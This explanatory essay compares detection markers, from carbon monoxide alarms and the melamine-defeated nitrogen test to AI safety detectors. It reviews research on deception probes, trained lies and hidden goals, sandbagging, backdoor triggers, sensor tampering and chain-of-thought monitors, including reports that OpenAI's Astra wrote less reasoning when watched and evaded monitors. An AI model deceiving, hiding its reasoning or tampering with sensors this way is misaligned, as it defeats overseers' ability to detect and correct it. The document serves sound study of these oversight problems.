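| 150 ppm | 10 to 50 minutes | 19 to 30 minutes |
| 400 ppm | 4 to 15 minutes | 4.2 to 7.1 minutes |

A device can be unreliable even when the marker it detects is reliable. Brookman cites earlier tests in which about 30% of alarms malfunctioned straight out of the box. *Indoor Carbon Monoxide* (McCann, Close and colleagues, 2013) studied 22,831 London homes with alarms. Over six months, gas engineers investigated 104 alarms. They disconnected a defective appliance in 36 cases and blamed misuse of a cooker in 11, so they found a likely source of the gas in at most 45% of cases. In 28 cases the alarm was faulty, low on battery or replaced. The engineers' findings are also an imperfect reference, because an engineer could arrive up to two days later, when the gas had dispersed,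 so some of the unexplained alarms may have been right.

The alarms also miss some harmful exposure. Those in the London homes did not sound below 50 ppm, but the World Health Organization's guideline is an average of no more than 9 ppm over eight hours. A household could exceed the guideline for months without hearing an alarm. The current US standard also excludes long-term, low-level exposure, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Even with a very good marker, someone has to choose a threshold and accept that any harm below it will go undetected.

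### How melamine defeated a protein test

Common tests for protein in milk measure nitrogen. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so laboratories usually multiply the amount of nitrogen by 6.25 to estimate the protein. This works well for unadulterated milk. In China, people at milk-collecting stations added melamine, a cheap industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to diluted milk, which made its protein content look higher than it was. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports 294,000 cases of illness and six deaths by December 2008.

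The World Health Organization cancer agency's *Some Chemicals That Cause Tumours of the Urinary Tract in Rodents* (IARC, 2019) gives melamine's nitrogen content as 66.6%. With a nitrogen-to-protein conversion factor of 6.25, adding 1% melamine therefore raises the apparent protein content by about 4.16 percentage points. In a sample of milk powders from children's homes, the median melamine concentration was 1,900 mg/kg, which would add about 0.8 points.

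The tests measured nitrogen correctly, so better calibration or a more precise instrument would not have helped. A validation study on unadulterated milk would have found them accurate, because nobody there would have had a reason to add melamine. The weakness was also old, since IARC dates the first known cases of melamine adulteration, in Italian fish meal, to the late 1970s.

*Melamine analysis at the forefront*, from AOCS, a professional society of oil chemists, reports that experts at a workshop on the melamine problem agreed that buyers need both a general method and a specific one. The general method measures nitrogen, and the specific one measures amino acids, the building blocks of protein. Melamine raises the nitrogen reading but not the amino acid reading. Amino acid analysis takes longer, so the choice resembles the one between a cheap and an expensive detector.

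Laboratories can also detect melamine reliably by testing for it directly. Gossner and colleagues cite a Canadian survey that found traces in 60 of 80 infant formulas, so a rule against any detectable melamine would have rejected three-quarters of them. But the highest trace was 0.35 mg/kg, which is below the usual limit of 1 mg/kg for infant food and less than one five-thousandth of the median in the Chinese powders. Almost any threshold between that trace and the Chinese median separates the two groups, but the test can't detect other adulterants.

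### The conditions for a marker

Comparing the carbon monoxide alarm with the nitrogen test suggests five conditions for a good marker:

| Condition | Carbon monoxide alarm | Nitrogen test for protein |
|---|---|---|
| The measured quantity is the hazard itself | Yes | No, nitrogen only accompanies protein |
| Normal and dangerous readings are far apart | Usually | Only in unadulterated milk |
| A stable law links the quantity to the reading | Yes | Yes |
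| Independent standards exist for calibration | Yes | Yes |
| Faking a safe reading is hard, or nobody gains by it | Yes, in most homes | No |

The nitrogen test measures nitrogen rather than protein, so a seller can add nitrogen without adding protein. A carbon monoxide alarm detects the dangerous gas itself, so anyone who silences it by removing the gas also removes the danger. The alternative is to interfere with the device, as some airline passengers do with smoke detectors so they can smoke in the lavatory. Laws and tamper-resistant hardware can protect a device from interference, but they can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

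The same conditions separate AI failures that have a narrow marker from those that don't:

| Failure | Measurable quantity | Is it the hazard itself? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked password or key | The exact string | Yes | Unlisted secrets and confidential facts in other words |
| Known malicious file | The file's fingerprint | Usually | New and altered files |
| Unauthorised network action | A logged connection | Yes, if a list defines what is allowed | Harm through permitted connections |
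| Dangerous technical instructions | Words, topics or a classifier's score | No | Meaning, accuracy and the reader's situation |
| Harmful intent | Nothing decisive in a single output | No | The intent itself |

### Leaked keys, known files and logged connections

A leaked access key is the closest AI equivalent of carbon monoxide. The string itself is dangerous, because anyone who reads it can use it. A detector can compare every output with a list of the operator's keys. A random key of 32 letters and digits has about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible values, so chance matches practically never happen. A four-digit code has 10,000, and the same digits often appear in dates and prices, so a detector for leaked four-digit codes would raise many false alarms.

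The operator can calibrate the detector with dummy keys, much as Brookman's colleagues used a standard gas. Its sensitivity should be 100% for exact copies of the strings on its list. Its sensitivity to leaks in general is unknown, because it misses secrets that nobody listed and confidential plans that a model describes in its own words.

Known malicious files also have a narrow marker. A standard formula turns a file's contents into a short fingerprint, and a detector checks that fingerprint against a list of known ones. Even a small change to the file gives a different fingerprint, so this method, like the melamine test, detects only what someone has already found. A match shows that the file is present, but not that anyone is misusing it, since a security researcher may have asked an agent to examine it.

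If an agent is allowed to contact only certain addresses, connecting to any other address breaks the rule by definition. A log outside the agent's control can record the connection, whatever the agent writes about its own actions. But if connections can bypass the logging system, a log with no violations doesn't show that the agent followed the rule. Some violations are also harmless, such as when a routine software update contacts an address that nobody thought to list. And an agent can do harm without breaking the rule, by deleting the wrong files or sending private data to a permitted address.

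Keyword rules don't satisfy the same conditions as exact matching, although the two look similar. A leaked key is dangerous wherever it appears, but a word such as "grass", which misled two of the models in Levi and colleagues' comparison, isn't dangerous by itself.

A marker is worth using even if it covers only part of the problem. Suppose 200 of the invented service's 1,000 unsafe outputs contain a listed key. Exact matching would catch all 200 with almost no false alarms, giving a precision near 100% and a sensitivity of 20%. If the operator then ran the simple cascade on everything else, and it caught 85.5% of the remaining 800 unsafe outputs, the total caught would be 884, compared with 855 for the cascade alone. Removing the 200 would also lower the base rate for the other detectors, so the expensive detector's precision on the remaining outputs would fall from 47% to 42%.

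### Dangerous instructions and harmful intent

Dangerous technical instructions have no comparable marker, because the same passage can help a vaccine maker or an attacker. How dangerous it is depends on whether the details are correct, what the reader already knows and what equipment the reader has. Any simple measure, such as the number of virology terms, is also high in scientists' ordinary work. Developers can't buy a certified sample of a dangerous answer, so they have to rely on experts, who disagree about borderline cases.

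Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that building a filter would be trivial if harm were easy to recognise in an output. Filters matter when harm is hard to judge. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The plan may contain no objectionable phrase, so someone would have to work out its consequences to see the harm.

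Some parts of the problem allow exact matching. A detector could compare genetic sequences in an output with those of listed pathogens, but it would miss instructions written in ordinary words. A topic filter such as OpenAI's can narrow the search, but it doesn't identify the harm.

Harmful intent can be impossible to detect from one output. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask how a past data breach happened want to copy it, and that they word the question exactly as everyone else does. Any detector given only the question and the answer will flag both groups at the same rate. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a flag leaves the odds of harmful intent at 1 to 999. More training data or a larger model can't help, because the text contains no information about who has harmful intent.

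The operator has to look for evidence elsewhere, such as the account's earlier requests or proof that the user works at a laboratory. These sources can help, but an attacker may spread requests across accounts, and a genuine scientist may have no proof available. To judge the model's own intent, researchers also look for signs of deception in its activations and written reasoning.

### Several weak signals together

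When a hazard has no single marker, several weak signals together may still identify it. Some smoke alarms combine a sensor that responds best to fast-burning fires with one that responds best to smouldering ones. To detect unsafe AI outputs, an operator might combine a topic score, a probe, the account's history and a record of the tools an agent used.

Suppose the operator of the invented service has five signals, each present in 80% of unsafe outputs and 20% of safe ones. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, so an alarm from one signal alone has a precision of 0.4%. If the signals are independent, requiring several of them gives much better results:

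| Rule | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three signals | 942 of 1,000 | 57,862 | 1.6% |
| At least four signals | 737 of 1,000 | 6,713 | 10% |
| All five signals | 328 of 1,000 | 320 | 51% |

Requiring three signals gives results close to the invented cheap detector's. Requiring all five gives slightly higher precision than the expensive detector but misses two-thirds of the unsafe outputs.

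The usual reply is that extra signals add little because real signals overlap, as the two detectors in a cascade often do. If all five signals always agreed, precision would still be 0.4%. If they formed two independent groups whose members always agreed, the combined likelihood ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16 and the precision at most 1.6%. The two protein tests are a better pair, because an adulterant that raises the nitrogen reading doesn't necessarily raise the amino acid reading.

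### What optimisation does to a marker

A measurement can be a good guide until people start trying to score well on it. A dairy that tests milk without the farmers' knowledge learns a lot from a high nitrogen reading. If the dairy announces that it pays by nitrogen content, some sellers will look for the cheapest way to raise the reading. More of the high-reading milk will then be bad, although the instrument hasn't changed. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law.

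Training can have the same effect on a detector. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a penalty. If they add a penalty for flagged outputs, the model may learn to produce fewer unsafe outputs, or to produce unsafe outputs that the detector doesn't flag. In either case, the invented cheap detector's flags could fall from 50,900 per million towards zero, so the flag rate wouldn't show which had happened. Another detector that uses different evidence and played no part in the training could help tell the two apart.

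Some alignment researchers argue that a detector loses much less of its value if developers use it only to choose among finished models. In their example, 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and the rest produce misaligned models, whose aims differ from what the developers intended. 90% of aligned models pass a test for misalignment, but only 10% of misaligned ones do. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

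Now suppose the developers train a model to pass the test. The example assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes, so a small adjustment is enough to make the model pass while leaving it misaligned. Almost every model passes after this training, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. The 10% figure is a judgement, since nobody can be sure how the extra penalty would change training.

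If the developers instead discard each model that fails and train another with a randomly chosen method, the 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, because they are sampling from the models that pass without training any model to pass. Only 18% of models pass, so they would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. That would be very expensive for a large model unless the methods differed only in a short final stage of training.

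Critics object that aligned models may be rarer than this and the tests worse. If 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing a test raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. Defenders of selection accept this, but point out that several decent independent tests could together be as good as one very good test. Passing seven independent tests this weak would raise the chance to 56%, because the odds would be 2⁷:99, or 128:99.

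The argument also assumes that each training method works or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep training new models until one passes will eventually get a pass in both cases, so the chance that the passing model is aligned is again 10%. Many failures along the way would be a warning, because aligned models rarely fail the test. Developers who stop after a few failures therefore keep some of the test's value.

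A service that regenerates a flagged reply until one passes has the same problem. If a request always leads to an unsafe reply, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 64% chance that an unsafe reply passes within 20 attempts. Regeneration is safer if the service refuses the request after one or two flags.

Real developers don't choose training methods at random either. They use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, and often keep the model with the highest score. Each of these choices makes the test somewhat less reliable. Experience with ordinary machine learning suggests that this effect is much weaker than that of training directly on the test, so there is still a case for using the test to select models. But the 50% in the example is closer to a best case than a forecast.

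### Whether a distinguishing signal must exist

A developer looking for a better detector assumes that good and bad cases differ in a way that some efficient procedure can recognise. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether this has to be true. It considers an AI that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. The sensors might show happy people because the people are happy or because the AI's action has tampered with the sensors, and the pictures could be identical. ARC hopes that the two predictions would still arise through different mechanisms inside the AI, which a detector could tell apart.

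Its main example of how this could fail comes from testing whether a number is prime. The Fermat test for a number n works as follows:

1. Choose a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Calculate aⁿ and find the remainder after dividing it by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

Every prime passes the test. For 7 and a = 3, the test calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Most composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) fail after one or two tries. For 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8 rather than 2. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every value of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 (561 − 1). Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons but give the same test result.

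The exceptions hardly matter when numbers are picked at random. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so more than 99.9% of the numbers that pass for every a are prime. But a search that adds another condition can turn up only exceptions. For example, no prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so if someone searches for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a, every result, such as 561, will be a false positive. ARC is concerned that an AI searching for actions that lead to good-looking sensor readings could similarly find the rare actions that tamper with the sensors.

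Better prime tests exist, so the example doesn't prove that some mechanisms are indistinguishable. The Rabin-Miller test also examines intermediate steps of the calculation. If n is prime, any number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n must itself leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. With a = 2, the calculation for 561 produces the remainder 67. Since 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, 561 can't be prime.

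ARC says it knows of no case with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. Yet it gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim is so sweeping that failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Even where a good test exists, training might find only a weaker one. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests without its false positives in the 1970s, and the Fermat test gives no clear indication of how to improve it. ARC makes clear that the 20% is a guess. It concerns a worst-case guarantee, and many useful detectors could exist even if that guarantee is false.

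Theoretical work also suggests that filters weaker than the models they guard have limits. Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models would accept harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can recognise. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) reports that harmful output falls with more filtering but levels off above zero.

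If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, training a model to report it honestly won't work, because there is no such procedure for training to find. Studying the model's internals has the same problem. One of ARC's fallback plans is to install many redundant sensors and study how each could fail, until tampering with all of them is harder than doing the intended task. An AI faking a safe result would then have to produce consistent evidence across all the sensors. ARC has two main worries about this plan. Relying on sensors to stay ahead of a capable system trying to defeat them would be unstable, and if all the readings end up in one data centre, a system that gained control of it could erase the evidence from every sensor at once.

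## Whether a model's internal state or reasoning reveals deception

A deceptive answer can have exactly the same wording as a sincere one, so a detector that reads only the answer can't tell them apart. The model's activations, or the reasoning it writes before answering, might still differ. Researchers have studied both as possible general markers of deception.

This work depends on saying what a model believes. Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps people predict its behaviour.

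### How a deception probe works

A deception probe usually looks for a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum of them that is high when the model deceives and low when it doesn't. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025:

1. Write pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to deceive.
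2. After each instruction, add a statement of fact with its last five words cut off.
3. Record one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens.
4. Fit a classifier that separates the honest activations from the deceptive ones.
5. To judge a new response, score each of its tokens and average the scores.
6. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of responses to ordinary requests.

The simplest classifier subtracts the average activations under honest instructions from those under deceptive ones and uses the differences as its weights. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged 2 and 1 under honest instructions and 3 and 4 under deceptive ones. The weights would be 1 and 3. An average honest token would score 5 (2 × 1 + 1 × 3), and an average deceptive one would score 15. A new token with activations 3 and 3 would score 12, which is closer to the deceptive average.

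When the same words follow both instructions, the probe can't rely on vocabulary. But it could learn to recognise an instruction to deceive, which wouldn't help detect deception by a model that hasn't been told to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also built a probe that uses a follow-up question. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The training examples include both lies the model then admits and lies it then denies, so the probe can't learn to rely on the answer alone.

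### Early results and a corrected threshold

In 2024, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared, and a follow-up study from Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect them. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model deceives anyone strategically. It may only have learned a reflexive response to the trigger, as the follow-up study itself suggested.

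Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues attempted a harder test. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to deceive and tested them in scenarios where models deceived without being told to. In one scenario, a model acting as a stock trader receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

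Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe had a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The probe judges a response by its average token score, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. Long responses supply most of the tokens, so a few short responses with high averages could have had too little influence on the threshold. With the threshold corrected to flag 1% of ordinary responses, sensitivity on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

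In the invented service, this correction would reduce precision from 8.8% to 6.8%. Even at 8.8%, the detector would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one.

### Lies of other kinds

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It includes lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies that researchers trained them to tell, and varies the subject of the lie and the reason for it. Cooney and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

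Errors in the labels could account for some of this. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, where a model answers a question wrongly when told that the right answer would cause harm. The checking model's labels differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If the checking model was always right, a perfect detector scored against the original labels would reach a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of only about 0.77.

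To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. Some invented academic citations, some did badly on purpose at mathematics in English, and others assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The team discarded any of these models' responses in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

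They then checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", in which the verb has a different ending if the speaker is a woman. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78% of such cases, which is some evidence that they had learned more than a fixed denial.

The detectors did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie:

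| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under the curve, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 in every column. Both probes still ranked many lies above honest answers, as their areas under the curve show, but the threshold set on ordinary responses didn't work well for the new models.

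The probes also failed for different reasons. When the team instructed an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an area under the curve of only 0.68, so it picks up a weak signal from this kind of lie even without the extra training. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training the lie into the model weakened this probe.

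An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. It had an advantage, though, because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

A single direction may not cover every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the wording of the training instructions explains 70.6% of the differences in their performance. Choosing the best single probe overall raised the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the probes were chosen using the test results, and an operator would also need to know in advance which type of deception to expect.

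### Larger probes with more training data

The best recent results come from training on many kinds of lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their larger probes read six layers and many tokens instead of one layer.

To score a response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and measure the probe's output twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores.

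They tested the probes on AI agents that did office and coding tasks while secretly pursuing a second task. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an area under the curve of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where a probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model, at a fraction of the cost.

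These results show that a probe can detect sabotage well with little compute. They are weaker evidence about spontaneous deception, because the agents had instructions to pursue the secret task. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the 1% threshold on the test data, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then used seven types of model organism from Cooney's team and added one of their own. They asked each model if it had a particular hidden goal and tested whether a probe could tell false denials from true ones. The probe's area under the curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the model that underperforms at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour. When they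 gave it one, the area under the curve rose to 0.93.

This is a clear improvement on the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues found, but Hollinsworth's team kept only lies that a monitor had already spotted in the model's reasoning, which may have left out harder ones. A simpler method did about as well, with a median area under the curve of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The team asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie.

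Whether a probe detects deception can depend on which user the model is talking to. The model that Hollinsworth's team added steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than flagging at random. An auditor who tested only the free version would therefore have missed the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to a free user.

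*AgentDecept* (2026) also shows that a probe with a high area under the curve can miss most deception at a low false-positive rate. Its probe for false statements by agents had an area under the curve of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe could therefore use only what GLM picked up from the text, and had no access to Gemini's internal state.

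### Why clear examples are missing

Smith and colleagues object that none of these tests can show whether a detector works on strategic deception, because nobody has examples known to be strategic. They give three reasons to doubt the usual examples.

A deceptive act may be a conditioned reflex. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. It may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation.

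Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way, but it often remains unclear whether the model is being deceptive. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which could have been a plan to fool the monitor or a learned habit of harsh wording.

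The model may also be playing a role. A prompt in MASK, a set of honesty tests, casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. The model may also be role-playing in the insider-trading test, where it is given the part of a trading bot with an invented name and history.

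Another model, Gemma 3, seemed to be following instructions. A user told it to reply with a single letter and said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which would make little sense if it were trying to deceive.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may be an honest mistake, even though Gemini gives a different answer without the prompt.

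### Possible ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways of obtaining better evidence. They think all five are worth pursuing but none is enough alone.

| Approach | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Examples are easier to produce | Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs still make labels uncertain |
| Take labels from written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
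| Train a chosen belief into a model | Researchers know which belief they intended | They still have to check that the model holds it |
| Study models doing realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | There are more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically |
| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

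Hollinsworth and colleagues take the first approach. They call a statement a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false, whatever the model's reason for making it. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model then reports that it passed, anyone can label the falsehood from the transcript. The team estimate that about 0.7% of their labels are wrong, using another AI model as the reference. Secret actions can be covered too, by asking the agent afterwards whether it did anything unrequested. If it denies having done so, the denial is a falsehood that a probe can score.

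This makes training data much easier to collect, but it changes what the detector measures, so it may flag an actor's lines and miss a true statement chosen to mislead. Labeling is still difficult for hidden goals, where the transcript doesn't show what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that to prove a model is lying, researchers must find its belief by some other method, so they can test detectors only on lies that at least one method can already reveal.

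A detector may still be useful before researchers have resolved this. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will add useful evidence to other checks. But they think detectors are far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. Smith and colleagues largely agree that an unproven detector could be informative, but argue that developers would need evidence of its reliability before taking a costly step such as pausing a release.

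The evidence a probe needs seems to depend on what its alarm triggers. An operator can use a probe to choose transcripts for human review if it finds more bad cases than random selection does. But if the probe does not flag a transcript, the operator learns little about whether the transcript contains strategic deception, because nobody has measured how often the probe misses it.

Better labels might also show that deception has no common internal signal. Smith and colleagues note that a probe can generalise only if some consistent internal process accompanies deception. They give the example of a chess program that often wins by moving one piece to uncover an attack from another. The program may have no component for that tactic, because it finds each instance through a separate search of possible moves. Deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no matching pattern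 in its activations.

### How OpenAI scores written reasoning

Current models usually need to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, so a deceptive plan may appear there in plain words. OpenAI's test suite for monitors that read this reasoning has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the three types, in which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer:

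- Intervention tests ask the same question with and without something that could influence the answer, such as a hint. The monitor has to judge whether the reasoning shows the hint's influence.
- Process tests ask the monitor to identify steps needed for the task, such as which theorem the model used.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the model's final response.

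The main score is called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that catches 80% of cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. For intervention tests, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the specificity term as the geometric mean of two values, one measured with the intervention and one without it.

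Like some other measures, g-mean² ignores the base rate, so a high score doesn't show that a monitor would be practical for rare misconduct. Both invented detectors would score 0.90, although the cheap one raises 50 times as many false alarms.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI attributed much of the decline from GPT-5 to mismatches between the monitor and the grader. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs.

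*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, but the reasoning didn't reveal a key influence on that answer.

OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can change its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

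### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Controllability was far higher in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. When the models' reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.5 Thinking did so only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The GPT-5.4 figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

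High controllability doesn't prove that a model will evade monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares the two abilities in 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the instruction and the test. But OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability directly and found a "substantial decrease", according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when monitors had the full context.

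*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of two test conditions, one that does not try to change the model's behaviour and one that encourages it to evade monitoring. Monitorability declined in OpenAI's standard tests even without that encouragement. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to tools. Monitorability fell further when researchers told Astra to evade the monitor.

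OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra can't yet consistently conceal its methods on harder problems. OpenAI also says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

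In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but if the flagging system relied on written reasoning, it may also have missed more of Astra's misbehavior. Checking the agents' actions without using their reasoning would help separate these explanations.

The causes of Astra's decline are uncertain. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing text. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy and extend this design until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily blame it for the decline.

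Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, which attributes the loss of transparency to growing ability, architecture, training methods and pressure to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. Developers may therefore be able to regain some transparency by using more computation. The study also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

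*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring about ordinary use. Thezvi expects monitors that read both reasoning and actions to catch some sabotage for now.

### What each candidate lacks

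Neither candidate meets the conditions that make carbon monoxide a good marker:

| Condition | Deception probe | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It measures the hazard itself | No, it measures activations that accompanied lies in training | Only if the model writes out its real plan |
| Normal and dangerous readings are far apart | On some tests, but less so for trained lies | When the model explains itself fully |
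| The relation is stable | No, it varies with the model, the type of lie and the persona | No, it weakened between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra |
| Independent standards exist | For contradictions in a transcript, but not for strategic deception | For planted hints, but not for strategic deception |
| Faking a safe reading is hard | Largely untested | No, Astra can do it in some tests |

Probes have one lasting advantage, which is that a model produces activations even when it writes no reasoning. OpenAI is investigating probes as an additional way to monitor Astra. However, neither Cooney's nor Hollinsworth's results come from models trained to fool the probe. A developer could accidentally create such a model by penalising it for setting off a probe. Cooney and colleagues recommend contests in which one team trains models to lie without being caught and another tries to detect the lies at an acceptable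 false-positive rate. These contests would show how easily a model can learn to get a safe reading while lying, but they would only cover lies that the first team could somehow verify.
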